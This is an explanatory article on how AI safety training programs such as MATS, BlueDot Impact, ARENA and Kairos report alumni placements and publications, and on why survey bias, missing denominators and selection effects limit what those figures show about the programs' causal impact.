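# How AI safety training programs such as MATS and BlueDot Impact report their own impact

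## What are these programs, and what do they count as impact?

AI safety training programs are courses, bootcamps and research fellowships for people who want to work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, such as misuse or loss of human control. The oldest, AI Safety Camp, began in 2018. Participants usually pay nothing, and philanthropic donors cover most of the cost. The programs are a form of field-building, work meant to increase the number or quality of people in a field rather than to do the field's research. Any good they do therefore comes later, through former participants who take jobs, write papers or start organisations. To show donors and applicants that this happens, the organisers publish figures on what their alumni go on to do.

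A good deal of money now depends on those figures. BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses, has raised $71 million, including $5 million in 2024 and $25 million in 2025, according to its *About us* page. Kairos (2026), which runs SPAR, a large research mentoring program, announced a grant of $50 million over two years from Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly named Open Philanthropy. Kairos had three employees in January 2026 and twelve when it announced the grant.

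### What the programs do

BlueDot Impact reaches the most people. It began in 2021 as reading groups at the University of Cambridge, opened its first AI safety course to 400 participants in 2022, and for some years taught under the name AI Safety Fundamentals. Its courses are short, free and online, and participants study in groups. BlueDot Impact counts more than 10,000 people trained, but that includes people who took its biosecurity courses, so fewer have studied AI safety or AI governance. It also runs in-person programs and has awarded $12.6 million in grants to people changing careers or starting projects.

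MATS, at the other end of the range, is a full-time research fellowship in which each fellow works under an established researcher. Some fellows stay on for an extension of several months. In the summer 2026 round, about 2,200 people applied and about 120 received offers, roughly one in eighteen, according to an unsigned working analysis of its admissions, MATS (2026). About 100 mentors take part in each cohort.

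Two other programs offer mentored research part-time. AI Safety Camp puts participants into project teams that work with a research mentor for a few weeks and write up their findings, according to an assessment by Holton and Yagudin that the camp's organisers commissioned. SPAR also pairs mentees with mentors. It received 6,000 applications for its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and Kairos expected to accept well over 500 people. Kairos also funds and mentors the organisers of university AI safety groups, and runs workshops of about 30 people who are considering a move into the field.

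The bootcamps teach skills and leave research mostly for later. ARENA brings a few dozen people to London for up to five weeks of machine learning engineering. They learn to build language models, examine their internal workings, train them and test them for dangerous behaviour. ML4Good's bootcamps are shorter and broader. It advertised its 2026 bootcamps in Europe as eight-day, residential and free to attend, with one track for technical work and another for governance and strategy. Carolina Oliveira, then on ML4Good's staff, told Gergő Gaspar in an interview that a typical round drew 130 to 150 applications for about 20 places, and that interviewers cared more about applicants' motivation and plans than their technical background.

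These differences matter when comparing the programs' results. MATS admits people who can already do research and gives them months of full-time work with a mentor, while a BlueDot course may be its participants' first introduction to AI safety. If a larger share of MATS fellows end up in AI safety jobs, that alone does not show that MATS is the better program.

### From enrolment to lower risk

All of these programs rely on roughly the same chain of events. Someone enrols, completes the program, perhaps writes a paper, takes a job in the field and does useful research there, and the research makes a catastrophe less likely. There are many published figures on applications, completions, papers and jobs, but few on what happens after someone takes a job. Citations and conference acceptances give some indication that other researchers thought a paper worth reading, but a well-cited paper can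 still do little for safety, and no one can measure how much a given paper lowered the risk.

Ines, a hypothetical doctoral student in physics, joins a three-month research program in January 2026, finishes it and posts a paper in May. Her completion of the program and her paper are outputs, which are things that a program or its participants produce. In September an AI safety organisation hires her. This is an outcome, a later change in a participant's situation. It is also a placement, which means that a participant took a job in the field after the program, whether or not the program was the cause.

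Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the program. We can learn very little about it from Ines's placement, because an alumni page would show one placement in each of these cases. Without the program, Ines might have stayed in physics, in which case it changed her career. Or the same organisation might have hired her in March 2027 anyway, and the program added six months of her work in the field, which is called acceleration. Or she might have signed her contract in December 2025, before the program began, in which case it may have made her better at the job but did nothing to get her hired.

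Some programs explicitly aim to speed up careers, which is a respectable goal. One of ARENA's four success criteria is to speed up participants' move into AI safety. In its 2024 alumni survey, MATS let respondents answer that the program had brought an outcome forward by more than six months, which at least distinguishes speeding up a career from starting a new one.

### What the programs track

| What they track | Example | How they usually learn of it |
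|---|---|---|
| People trained | BlueDot Impact's 10,000 course participants | Enrolment records |
| Skills | ARENA's self-ratings out of ten | Surveys before and after |
| Papers and citations | MATS's count of published results | Surveys, searches of public databases |
| Career switches and placements | Kairos's count of full-time roles | Surveys, searches of public profiles |
| Organisations founded | Apollo Research, which a MATS alumnus co-founded | Surveys, staff knowledge |
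| Connections | Contacts that participants made at ARENA | Open survey questions |
| Testimonials | Alumni quotations | Staff selection |

These categories are broader than they sound. In a retrospective on a 2024 extension phase, MATS counted papers, forum posts and codebases as published results. That is reasonable in a field where much serious work appears on forums, but readers who take "published" to mean peer-reviewed will overestimate the results. Similarly, "working in AI safety" can mean doing independent research on a short grant, working on a safety team at an AI company, or doing other work at such a company.

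Most figures on alumni come from opt-in surveys. People with good news have more reason to reply, so readers need to know the response rate, the share of people sent a survey who answered it. In its working analysis of an alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025, which had 123 respondents, MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni are heavily over-represented and treats the answers as closer to an upper bound on the program's impact. ML4Good tries to reduce this bias. Oliveira told Gaspar that participants agree before they arrive to complete the surveys that follow the bootcamp, though they sign nothing.

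Staff, or increasingly an AI agent, search for each former participant on LinkedIn, personal websites and author lists. This can reach people who ignore surveys, but it misses those who have no public profile or describe their work vaguely. Holton and Yagudin used both methods for AI Safety Camp, surveying participants and also tracking them independently.

Almost all the impact figures depend partly on staff judgement, since someone has to decide which employers count, and some depend on it entirely. Kairos estimates that the most promising people in its programs now start to have an impact within five to nine months, rather than the one to three years it once assumed. The estimate covers perhaps the top tenth of SPAR participants and the top 30% of university group organisers, as staff rank them, and is based on how quickly those people have lately been changing course. It may well be right,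 but outsiders can't check it, and it doesn't cover the typical participant.

### Headcounts and missing denominators

The same 2026 announcement contains Kairos's main placement figure. In what it calls a shallow retrospective, Kairos identified around 80 people who took full-time roles at core AI safety organisations after attending its programs. An AI agent used all the historical program data to search for former participants in such roles. Staff then checked each match by hand and decided whether the employer met their standard for a mission-aligned organisation. Kairos considers the count conservative. The manual check should have removed most false matches, but the count omits anyone the agent missed, so the true number could well be higher.

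Kairos does not report how many people it searched for. Eighty placements would be one in five if it searched for 400 former participants, but one in fifty if it searched for 4,000. The total could be large, since SPAR alone expects more than 500 mentees in a single round. A low rate would not make the programs a failure, because Kairos deliberately builds ones that cost little per extra participant and expects most of the value to come from a few people. But without the total, a funder cannot work out how often the programs lead to a job. Kairos also attributes a large fraction of the 80 placements mainly to its own efforts. It says that many of these people had dealt with no other AI safety program and that surveys before and after support the claim, but it does not publish the survey results alongside the count.

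The Talos Fellowship, which prepares people for careers in AI policy, does give a denominator. Its figure, from an appeal for donations, is 70% of alumni (58 of 83). LASR Labs, a London program in which small teams write research papers, has told prospective applicants that 90% of its alumni "have gone on to work in AI safety/security". This is the highest of these rates and the hardest to use, because LASR Labs gives no number of alumni, date or method, and "gone on to work" could include people who have since left. Its cohorts have only 12 to 16 members, so a handful of people could shift the percentage noticeably. As of 2026, neither organisation had published an impact report that would supply the missing details.

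### ARENA's before-and-after surveys

ARENA publishes a long report after each program. The latest report covers the program that ran from 25 May to 26 June 2026, which drew 571 applications. It gives the number of offers as 30 in one place and 35 in another. The second figure fits better, since 27 people started and eight could not come. One participant left early, and the other 26 all completed surveys before the first day and on the last, so non-response did not skew the results for those who finished.

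ARENA's participants rated their own skills out of ten at the start and end of the program. The average rose from 3.0 to 6.0 in reinforcement learning (training a system through rewards) and from 3.7 to 7.3 in evaluations (testing what AI models can and will do). Self-ratings can be inaccurate, so ARENA also asked participants at the end how accurate their first ratings had been. Most thought they had been about right, but a significant minority thought they had underrated themselves, so some of their apparent gain was skill they already had.

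ARENA also asked participants how long they would have taken to learn the same material alone. Their average answer was 9.6 weeks, compared with the four weeks ARENA took to teach it. This counterfactual estimate is rough because participants were guessing about a course of study they never undertook. One participant thought the program's main benefit was the structure and motivation to do the work at all, rather than speed.

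ARENA's job figures need the most careful reading. On the last day, six of the 26 held confirmed full-time positions in AI safety that would start within four months. ARENA notes in its report that all six had secured these positions before the program began, so the program cannot have got them the jobs, although they will count as placements in the ordinary sense once they start work. Another six were in hiring processes, two of which came about because the person was at ARENA or in the shared office that hosts it. ARENA describes these two as "counterfactual placements", which is premature because neither person had been hired yet. Of the other 14, eight were applying for jobs in the field, five planned to, and one was heading for a neighbouring field. The final day is too early to find many new jobs, and ARENA expects a fuller picture in the following months.

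The percentages ARENA reports for what participants valued depend on the choice of denominator. When asked for their most valuable gain, 18 of the 26 participants mentioned skills and knowledge, and 12 mentioned personal connections. ARENA reports these as 46% and 31% because it divides by the 39 separate points that participants made. As shares of participants, they would be 69% and 46%.

### ML4Good's costs and its 2026 assessment

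ML4Good is unusual in having reported what its results cost. Oliveira told Gaspar that its bootcamps cost about €30,000 on average, with the cheapest costing €22,000 for 20 people and a larger one about €40,000 for 26. Teaching staff were the biggest expense, followed by the venue. For 20 participants, the average is about €1,500 each. Good Ventures, a foundation that funds grants on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, lists a two-year grant of £709,496 to ML4Good.

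Cost per outcome can be much higher than cost per participant. If two of the 20 participants later took jobs in the field, each placement would have cost €15,000; if five did, each would have cost €6,000. A fully loaded figure would also include permanent staff and other overheads that a single bootcamp's budget can leave out. In 2026 ML4Good published an impact assessment, first written for a funding application, that gives a fully loaded cost per outcome and the response rate of the alumni survey it relies on.

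The assessment also extrapolates from alumni who replied to those who did not, which can change the result a great deal. For example, if 60 of 100 alumni answer a survey and 12 report jobs in AI safety, the placement rate is 12% assuming the other 40 have no such jobs, and 20% assuming they have them at the same rate. The second assumption lowers the cost per placement by two fifths, with no change in the number of reported jobs. ML4Good chose its outcome measures before sending the survey, which made it harder to pick whichever measure came out best, but it did not choose them before the bootcamps. It has not yet published results for a comparison group of similar people who did not take part, but says it will aim to do so for its next cohort.

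## What have MATS and BlueDot Impact reported about their alumni?

### The 2024 survey of MATS alumni

Missing replies also limit what readers can learn from MATS's best-known alumni survey. In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of those 72, 78% were doing alignment work, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. This figure combines the 49% who had jobs or internships in alignment or control (keeping AI systems in check even if they are misaligned) with the 29% who were doing alignment research independently.

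Seventy-two replies at 46% imply about 157 alumni, so about 85 did not answer. The 78% amounts to 56 people. What share of all alumni were doing alignment work depends on the other 85:

| Assumption about the 85 who did not reply | Share of all 157 in alignment work |
|---|---|
| None does alignment work | 36% |
| They do it half as often as respondents | 57% |
| They do it as often as respondents | 78% |
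| All do alignment work | 90% |

Neither extreme is believable. The true share was probably below 78%, since people with good news are more likely to reply, but busy researchers ignore surveys too. The strictest count includes only people known to have a job or internship in the field, which lowers the minimum to 22% of all alumni. It leaves out independent research, which can be serious work but can also be what people do while they look for a job. One respondent had been applying for AI safety positions for years and found living on short-term grants too stressful.

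Since leaving MATS, 54% of respondents had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. MATS reports that 64% accepted an offer, but this is 64% of the people in that group who gave details. Even if all 39 people in the group gave details, only about 25 accepted offers, roughly a third of respondents. Asked how MATS had helped with these applications, 49% mentioned better research or technical skills and 38% mentioned credentials that employers would recognise. Another 8% thought it had not contributed.

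About two thirds of respondents (68%) had published alignment research during or since the program. The most common form was a post on LessWrong (45%), an online forum where many AI safety researchers share their work. MATS also reports that 78% of respondents thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. Only about 49 of the 72 respondents had published anything, so this cannot be 78% of all respondents. If it is 78% of those who had published, it represents about 38 people, or 53% of all respondents. MATS combines the two answers, so people with a slight doubt are counted together with people who were nearly sure. Some respondents thought MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months (10%) or by one to six months (14%), and 8% thought it had made the work much better.

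Respondents could also describe other outcomes in their own words. Several had founded organisations, and they gave MATS varying amounts of credit. One wrote that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, would not exist without MATS. The respondent from Timaeus, another research organisation, thought something like its research agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but more than a year later. The founder of Cadenza Labs thought it probably would not have existed without MATS, and the founder of PRISM Eval said "possibly". These answers are more informative than a count of start-ups because they distinguish organisations that may owe their existence to MATS from those it only sped up.

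Fellows valued the people they met at least as much as the teaching. Of the respondents, 82% called their peers a significant or the most valuable part of the program, and 72% said the same of mentorship. About 63% had met a research collaborator, and 15% had made none of the kinds of connection MATS asked about. Fellows in the summer 2023 program received $4,800 a month, but 30% of respondents said they would have taken part without pay.

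### Negative effects and work on AI capabilities

MATS also asked whether it had made any of these outcomes worse. Many alumni answered no. MATS does not say how many answered otherwise, but it quotes several complaints. One fellow had strained relations with a doctoral supervisor by taking time away for unrelated work. Another would probably have become a better engineer by staying in a machine learning job with harder technical problems. A third resented losing research time to a research proposal and a five-minute talk. One found the experience slightly negative, felt out of place in the AI safety community and became less involved. Another respondent now expected to go into technical research because of MATS, but was less than 70% sure this was a good thing.

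A more serious worry is that a safety program might train people who go on to do capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful. MATS originally reported that 7% of respondents, or five people, were doing this, and later corrected the figure to 1.4%, or one person. Two of the five were outside the survey's scope because they had not completed the program before winter 2023–24. Two more first answered in September 2024, after the cutoff for the analysis. Adding those two back would give three of 74, or 4.1%, but MATS considers that misleading because several other alumni also replied late and would have to be added too. Of the three people within scope, two worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, at Anthropic, and one of them also worked on alignment. The third was at a start-up incubator and described the work as boosting AI safety.

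The correction is reasonable, but a percentage based on one person is unreliable. MATS has since used later data on its alumni's careers to put the ratio of safety roles to capabilities roles at eight to one. If 80% of alumni work in safety, as MATS now claims, about 10% would work in capabilities, roughly seven times the share in the survey. The share may be higher because later cohorts made different choices, because MATS counted differently, or because alumni who went into capabilities were less willing to reply in 2024. MATS argues in its defence that far fewer people work on safety than on capabilities, so each addition to safety matters more, and a program can do good overall even if some of its fellows go on to work on capabilities.

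### What MATS has reported since

Mentors' expectations for the winter 2023–24 program can be compared with what some of the fellows later did. At the end of the program, MATS asked mentors to assess 56 fellows. The mentors thought 77% could write a first-author paper for a top conference and 41% could get a job offer from a safety team at an AI lab. Thirty-six people then took part in a four-month extension. MATS says that 50 had applied and that it selected participants based on their mentors' endorsement, the quality of their research plans and whether they had secured funding. The participants were therefore a strong group even among MATS fellows.

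About five months after the extension ended, MATS heard from 18 of the 36 fellows. Eleven (61%) were working full-time on AI safety, four (22%) were doing some safety-related work, and three (17%) were unemployed. Because the other 18 are missing from the data, the share of all 36 working full-time on safety could have been anywhere from 31% to 81%. Most fellows had hoped to join a frontier lab, one of the companies that build the most advanced models, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to do so and succeeded. One person had joined such a lab in a technical role outside safety. These results don't prove the mentors wrong, because they were judging what fellows could do and getting a job also requires a vacancy, but mentors' predictions on the last day are a poor substitute for data on actual placements.

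MATS openly called the situation of its three unemployed fellows a partial failure of its preparation for life after the program. Some of its figures conflict. It gives the share working at safety organisations as 6% in one place and about 17% in another. The higher figure fits better, because three of the 18 fellows worked at such organisations. The others were six independent researchers, four doctoral students, three unemployed fellows, one person in industry and one co-founder. MATS also says in one place that 57% of the whole cohort had a peer-reviewed paper, and in another that 57% of those with published results did. About 75% had published results, so the second version would mean only 43% of the cohort had a peer-reviewed paper.

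The only published results of the survey from the third quarter of 2025 are in the same unsigned analysis as the admissions figures. MATS produced that analysis in May 2026 to help it choose fellows for autumn 2026. It gives no response rate. Of the 123 respondents, it covers the 106 whose latest cohort was the fourth or later, because MATS had application data only for those cohorts. Thirty-three of the 106 belonged to the eighth cohort, which ran in summer 2025, so they answered during the program or soon after it, too early for their answers to show much about their careers.

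The employment figures in this analysis are not usable as they stand. MATS reports in its summary that 50% to 80% or more of respondents in each cohort work at AI safety organisations, but the range in its table is 83% to 100%. Adding up the cohorts gives about 101 of the 106 respondents at safety organisations and about 86 at frontier labs, so at least 81 people would have to be in both groups. Some people do work on safety at a frontier lab, but it is implausible that three quarters of respondents do, and an error in sorting the answers seems more likely.

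The publication figures look more sensible. About 68 of the 106 (64%) reported a publication since MATS, and about a third reported a paper at a top conference. As expected, the rates are lowest in the most recent cohorts, who have had little time to write.

MATS concludes that alumni named skills less often than connections and credentials as ways the program helped them, which again contradicts its own table. In the table, more respondents named increased research or technical skill (32) than a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) or a mentor's reference (21). The conclusion holds only if connections, CVs and references are combined into one category, which may count some people two or three times. Skills also came ahead of credentials in the 2024 survey.

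When MATS published the 2024 analysis, it said it was separately researching where every alumnus worked and would share the results. Later, in a call for applicants to its ninth program, MATS claimed that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security, and that 10% had co-founded active start-ups in the field. In the call for summer 2026, MATS repeated both figures as approximations but no longer limited them to alumni who graduated before 2025. It also counted 446 fellows and more than 150 co-authored papers, or about one paper for every three fellows.

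If MATS got the 80% by looking up every alumnus, the people who did not answer the 2024 survey were doing about as well as those who did, and the true figure then was near 78%. But MATS does not say in its calls for applicants how it reached the number, how many people it failed to find or what counts as "safety/security", which is a broader category than alignment. In 2026 MATS's leadership said an updated impact analysis was in progress, but MATS does not appear to have published it by early December.

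### BlueDot Impact's 2022 course

BlueDot Impact has also followed up everyone offered a place on an alignment course that its founders ran in 2022 while they worked for EA Cambridge, a local effective altruism group. They made offers to 342 of 450 applicants (76%). From application forms, CVs and LinkedIn profiles, BlueDot Impact estimated that 18 of the 342 (5%) already worked on AI safety. In early 2024 it searched for each person online, sent out a survey, and counted 123 who were working on AI safety roughly full-time. That is 36% of the 342, though BlueDot Impact published 37%.

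This design is stronger than a survey alone because the denominator is everyone who received an offer, including people who never turned up, whom the organisers could not reliably identify in 2022. Its weakness is that staff had to judge whether someone's work was motivated by AI safety.

BlueDot Impact then divided the increase of 105 people by what they had written when they applied. Twenty had expressed no interest in an AI safety career. The other 85 wanted one and had tentative plans. BlueDot Impact believes the course helped them find roles sooner and do more good in them, but it does not estimate how much sooner. In its conclusion, it treats all 20 people in the first group as people who would not be in the field without the course, but earlier in the study it claims this only for "most" of them. It is unclear whether application forms can establish this.

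The course cost £440 per student, or about £150,500 for 342 places. That is about £1,430 for each of the 105 additional people in the field and £7,520 for each of the 20. If "most of the 20" meant only 11, the second figure would rise to about £13,700. But dividing by 20 leaves out the value of people entering the field sooner. If the course brought in the other 85 six months early, on average, it added more than 42 years of work.

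These figures are probably lower than the full cost. BlueDot Impact does not break down the £440, so it is unclear whether that includes the salaries of the person who spent three months full-time on logistics or the two who spent two weeks on applications. It may also leave out the design of the curriculum and any time that discussion leaders gave for free. It certainly leaves out the students' own time and any later fellowship or grant that helped them into a job. Comparing the result with the cost of research would require counting all of these.

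### BlueDot Impact's other claims

BlueDot Impact's general impact report for 2023 has no comparable figures. BlueDot Impact describes a new website, automated scheduling and a system for tracking attendance, and says it could now launch a course every month instead of every four or five months. It counts more than 2,000 graduates of its AI safety courses since 2022 and estimates that over 100 local groups were using its curricula. Its evidence that students benefited is a selection of testimonials about new contacts and greater confidence in discussing AI governance. These are real achievements for a small organisation, but they mostly concern the quality and scale of teaching. The report does not include the number of graduates who had taken jobs in the field.

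As of November 2026, BlueDot Impact told prospective students on its website that "25% of our graduates land impactful roles within six months". It did not define an impactful role or say which graduates the figure covered, how many it tracked, or how it tracked them. If the rate applied to all of its more than 10,000 alumni, at least 2,500 people would have landed such roles.

Other BlueDot Impact pages suggest fewer. In a 2025 job advertisement, BlueDot Impact said that around 1,000 of the roughly 5,000 people it had trained were graduates in high-impact jobs. On its *Technical AI Safety* course page, it says that hundreds of the more than 10,000 people trained are "now working on making AI go well". These statements could all be true, since some people enrol without graduating, the 25% may describe only recent courses, and the 1,000 may include biosecurity jobs or people who already had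 such jobs when they enrolled. But nobody can tell without definitions, and the 2022 study remains the better guide even though BlueDot Impact has since changed its courses a great deal.

### Clay's dataset of fellowship alumni

*Where do AI safety fellows go?*, by Christopher Clay, is the best outside check on the placement figures. It compiles 647 LinkedIn profiles of current participants and alumni from nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS. None of the nine is a BlueDot Impact course, so the dataset cannot be used to test the 25% claim. Clay appears to have gathered the profiles in the summer of 2025 and published the results around the end of that year. The January 2024 date sometimes given for the work cannot be right, because MATS's first four programs had produced only about 157 alumni by then, and Clay thinks the profiles cover no more than half of all alumni.

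About 80% of the people in the dataset were working in AI safety, in line with MATS's own claim. Clay had no formal definition of AI safety work, and calls the result directional because it came from a quick analysis that used AI tools and subjective judgement to decide who counted. Clay also estimated that about 30 people, or 4.5%, worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams.

The agreement with MATS's figure is some reassurance that MATS did not simply pick a flattering number, but the dataset has a gap much like that of the 2024 survey. It includes only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, which Clay estimates is a third to a half of alumni, and people who have left the field have less reason to mention it. If the profiles cover half of all alumni and 80% of those people work in AI safety, then at least 40% of all alumni do. If the profiles cover a third, the minimum is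 27%. A reader suggested that senior researchers might remove the fellowship from their profiles to avoid unwanted messages, which could bias the data the other way.

The dataset is more informative about how people move between programs. Of the 647 people, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Clay found 13 people who had gone directly between MATS and SPAR, nine between MATS and AI Safety Camp, and seven between MATS and ARENA. If one of them now has a job in AI safety, both programs can honestly list that placement, so adding up the programs' totals would overstate how many people they have brought into the field together.

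## Do the reported outcomes show what the programs caused?

When two programs count the same placement, the count doesn't show whether the person needed both programs, one or neither. Finding out requires estimating counterfactual impact, and the most useful evidence for that is a comparison group. In 2026 Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, searched the public material of 17 programs for comparison groups and other signs of careful measurement. She used AI to find the figures and checked each against the live page.

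| What Thomas-Walters looked for | Programs that had published it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group or follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| The full cost per outcome, including overheads | 1 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its outcome claims | 2 |
| Caveats next to the headline figure | 2 |

The 17 organisations in Thomas-Walters's audit are not all independent, because she listed Kairos and its program SPAR separately. Her claim that every program turns away a large majority of applicants is also too broad, since BlueDot Impact made offers to 76% of the applicants for its 2022 course. But MATS and ML4Good both replied to the audit, and neither pointed to a comparison group that she had missed. ML4Good was not one of the 17, but the audit prompted it to publish its 2026 impact assessment.

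Thomas-Walters gives several reasons why the programs measure so little. Most last less than six months, and few of their staff have training in evaluation. Evaluation also takes time away from training people, which matters more if dangerous AI is only a few years away. Thomas-Walters still thinks the programs could study past cohorts cheaply without slowing anything down. Ryan Kidd, who helps lead MATS, suggested that AI Safety Camp commissioned its outside assessment because it was struggling to raise money, and that better-funded programs had less incentive to do the same. He added that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail but never published the results.

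### Selection effects

A program that admits one applicant in eighteen will probably have successful alumni even if it teaches them nothing. Their success would then be a selection effect, meaning that it reflects who the program admitted rather than what it did for them. The clearest example is the six ARENA participants who had secured AI safety jobs before the course began.

MATS has some data on how much its fellows' later success depends on what they bring to the program. In *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, part of its 2026 working analysis, MATS built a statistical model for each of four cohorts to predict which fellows would later publish. The models scored a fellow who later published above one who did not 72% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures are probably too high, because MATS tested the models on the same fellows it had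 used to build them, between 21 and 87 per cohort. In the two latest cohorts, the best predictor was reviewers' score for an applicant's existing publication record. Some of the papers MATS counts therefore come from people who were already publishing when they applied.

In MATS's 2024 survey, 30% of the 72 respondents said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters saw this as another sign of selection. She argued that people this committed are the most likely to have entered alignment research anyway, so MATS may be measuring its skill at choosing people and reporting it as the effect of the program. Their willingness to attend unpaid is weaker evidence than she suggests. Some may have been willing because they saw no other way to work with a good mentor, and the program could matter a great deal to them. Respondents also answered after the program, when they knew what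 they had gained from it.

Her other example was MATS's decision to combine "possibly" and "probably" when it reported how many publications might not have happened without it. The number of extra publications depends heavily on how many people gave each answer. Suppose about 38 people gave one of the two, and that "possibly" means a one-in-four chance that MATS made the difference and "probably" means three in four. MATS would then be responsible for about 10 of their publications if everyone answered "possibly" and about 29 if everyone answered "probably". MATS could narrow this range by publishing how many people gave each answer.

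Even then, the figure would depend on people's guesses about what they would have done without the program. One respondent thought that without MATS they would have spent more time learning to code and done similar theoretical research later, so the program had mostly changed the order in which they did things. MATS warned in its analysis of the 2025 survey that the credit alumni give it is subjective and "not a controlled estimate". A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving argues in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that the funder's survey work and many conversations suggest large effects from past programs, but people's own accounts of what influenced them rely on the same kind of guess.

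BlueDot Impact's study of its 2022 course partly avoids this problem by counting how many participants worked in AI safety before and after the course. But most of the additional people working in the field afterwards had already wanted such a career when they applied, and the field was growing, so some of them would have found jobs without the course. Jamie Bernardi, who had run the courses, wrote in 2024 that people take a course "because they're already interested in the topic", and that organisers will therefore never know which later steps the course caused.

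BlueDot Impact could get some evidence of what its 2022 course caused by searching online for the 108 applicants who received no offer, as it did for those offered a place. If about 36% of them were also working on AI safety by early 2024, the same share as among people offered a place, the course probably made little difference to who entered the field. If only 10% were, the course might explain some of the 26-point gap, though BlueDot Impact's choice of stronger applicants would explain some of it too.

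### Speeding up careers

Kidd objected that critics were judging MATS by the wrong goal. He wrote that its main aim is acceleration, and that it doesn't need to be the only reason its fellows get hired. MATS deliberately picks the strongest applicants and gives them a mentor, colleagues, computing power and staff support. Kidd also argued that fellows would go elsewhere if they had a better option, since MATS pays modestly and carries less prestige than a full-time job at a leading AI safety organisation.

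This is a fair argument that fellows considered MATS their best option when they accepted, but it doesn't show how long they would have needed to find a job without the program. The figures Kidd cited from the 2024 survey are alumni's estimates of how much sooner they published. MATS has published no comparable figures on how much sooner its fellows start their first job in the field, which would test its aim more directly.

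A comparison group could supply those figures, as Thomas-Walters pointed out, because the date on which someone starts a first job is often public. But researchers would have to check employment more than once. Suppose that 60% of fellows and 30% of similar non-fellows work in AI safety after six months, and that 70% of both groups do after two years. Researchers who checked only at two years would find no effect. If the gap had closed steadily, though, the fellows would have worked in AI safety for an average of 2.7 months more than the non-fellows during the 18 months between the two dates.

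### Randomising places

A lottery provides the most reliable comparison group. If MATS chose at random among its best applicants, those admitted and those rejected would be alike on average in talent and motivation, so a large enough difference in their later outcomes would be due to the program. Someone with experience of global health programs suggested that MATS do this for one round.

Kidd thought its drawbacks were too great. Established researchers volunteer as mentors and choose their own fellows, and the best mentors want to work only with the best applicants. Kidd considers strong mentors much rarer than strong fellows, so giving a mentor a weaker fellow would waste the mentor's time and might drive them away. The most important results, such as new organisations, leading roles and major research, also take 6 to 18 months to appear, which he considers a long wait when advanced AI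 may be only a few years off.

The lottery might do less harm than Kidd fears if MATS limited it to applicants whom a mentor considered equally good. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, another part of the working analysis, concludes that fine ranking among the strongest applicants "is largely guesswork". But mentors see more than the application form, and some would still resent losing their first choice.

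Thomas-Walters replied that urgency is a reason to study past cohorts. Such a study would not require randomisation, assigning a mentor an unwanted fellow or weakening a cohort. The delay would also matter less, because more than 18 months have passed since many fellows and rejected applicants learned whether they had been accepted.

### Comparing applicants near the cutoff

Thomas-Walters prefers regression discontinuity, which compares applicants just above and just below the admission cutoff. In 2018 Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt used a similar comparison for early-career research grants, and Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee studied a start-up accelerator that scored its applicants.

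A hypothetical program admits everyone who scores at least 70 out of 100. Its researchers choose an outcome, such as full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, and then measure it for applicants on both sides of the cutoff. Among rejected applicants, 20% of those who scored 50 and 30% of those who scored 60 work in the field, so a straight line through those points reaches 40% at 70. Among admitted applicants, the share is 65% at 80 and 75% at 90, so a straight line through those points reaches 55% at 70. The estimated effect of an offer is the gap between the two lines at the cutoff, 15 percentage points.

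Comparing everyone admitted with everyone turned down would give a difference of 35 points if applicants' scores were spread evenly between 50 and 90. Of those, 20 points are a selection effect, because applicants with higher scores do better whether or not they get in. The researchers should also allow for people who decline their offers. If three quarters of those just above the cutoff attend and nobody below it does, the effect on those who attend is 15 divided by 0.75, or 20 points.

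This works only if people on either side of the cutoff are otherwise similar, and there is some evidence that they are. Lawrence Chan's *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (2023) includes figures from an anonymous senior researcher who had met 60 junior people interested in AI safety. The researcher rated how promising each had seemed at the time and seemed now. On a ten-point scale, the average change was only 0.05, but the standard deviation was 1.37, which is large given that most ratings were between 5 and 8. The two people who now ranked highest had at first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". However, the researcher reconstructed the early ratings from memory and based them on meetings rather than applications.

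MATS tested how well the application data of fellows it had admitted explained the ratings mentors later gave them for skill, execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its mission. The data explained 8% of the variation in the seventh cohort (57 fellows), 34% in the eighth (67) and 26% in the ninth (55). MATS summarises this as less than 25%, but only the seventh cohort's figure is that low. MATS also found that a coding test predicted who got in but barely correlated with mentors' ratings in any of the three cohorts.

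These results cover only fellows who had already been good enough to get in, so they don't mean that selection is random. Application data might predict performance much better across the whole pool of applicants, most of whom MATS rejected. Mentors' ratings are also imprecise. But a study near the cutoff only needs small differences in rank to be poor predictors of ability.

MATS has no single cutoff that would suit the method. In summer 2026, it used AI-graded scores to cut about 2,200 applicants to about 600, whom mentors then ranked. According to MATS, those near the bottom of the 600 almost never made a mentor's list, so passing the cutoff hardly changed their chance of a place. MATS also let through some people who scored below the cutoff, as it explains in *Did the special-advance pathways add value?*. It would be better to compare the last people each mentor made an offer to with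 the first people on that mentor's waiting list.

Some programs admit everyone who meets a fixed standard. Regression discontinuity, which compares applicants just above and just below a cutoff, doesn't require the cutoff to be arbitrary, although a reviewer who has rated hundreds of applicants, including for ML4Good, objected that a fixed standard isn't. Using the same standard across cohorts would make it easier to pool their results. The reviewer also expected little difference between the last person admitted and the first one turned down.

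The outcomes of rejected applicants may not show what would have happened to participants without the program. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 569 of the roughly 2,200 applicants in 2026 (26%) said they had applied before. If some rejected applicants get in later or join another program, comparing them with participants will understate the effect of training. Rejection can also discourage people, which would make the program look more effective than it was. Chan had spoken to a few people who gave up on AI safety after MATS or another program turned them down.

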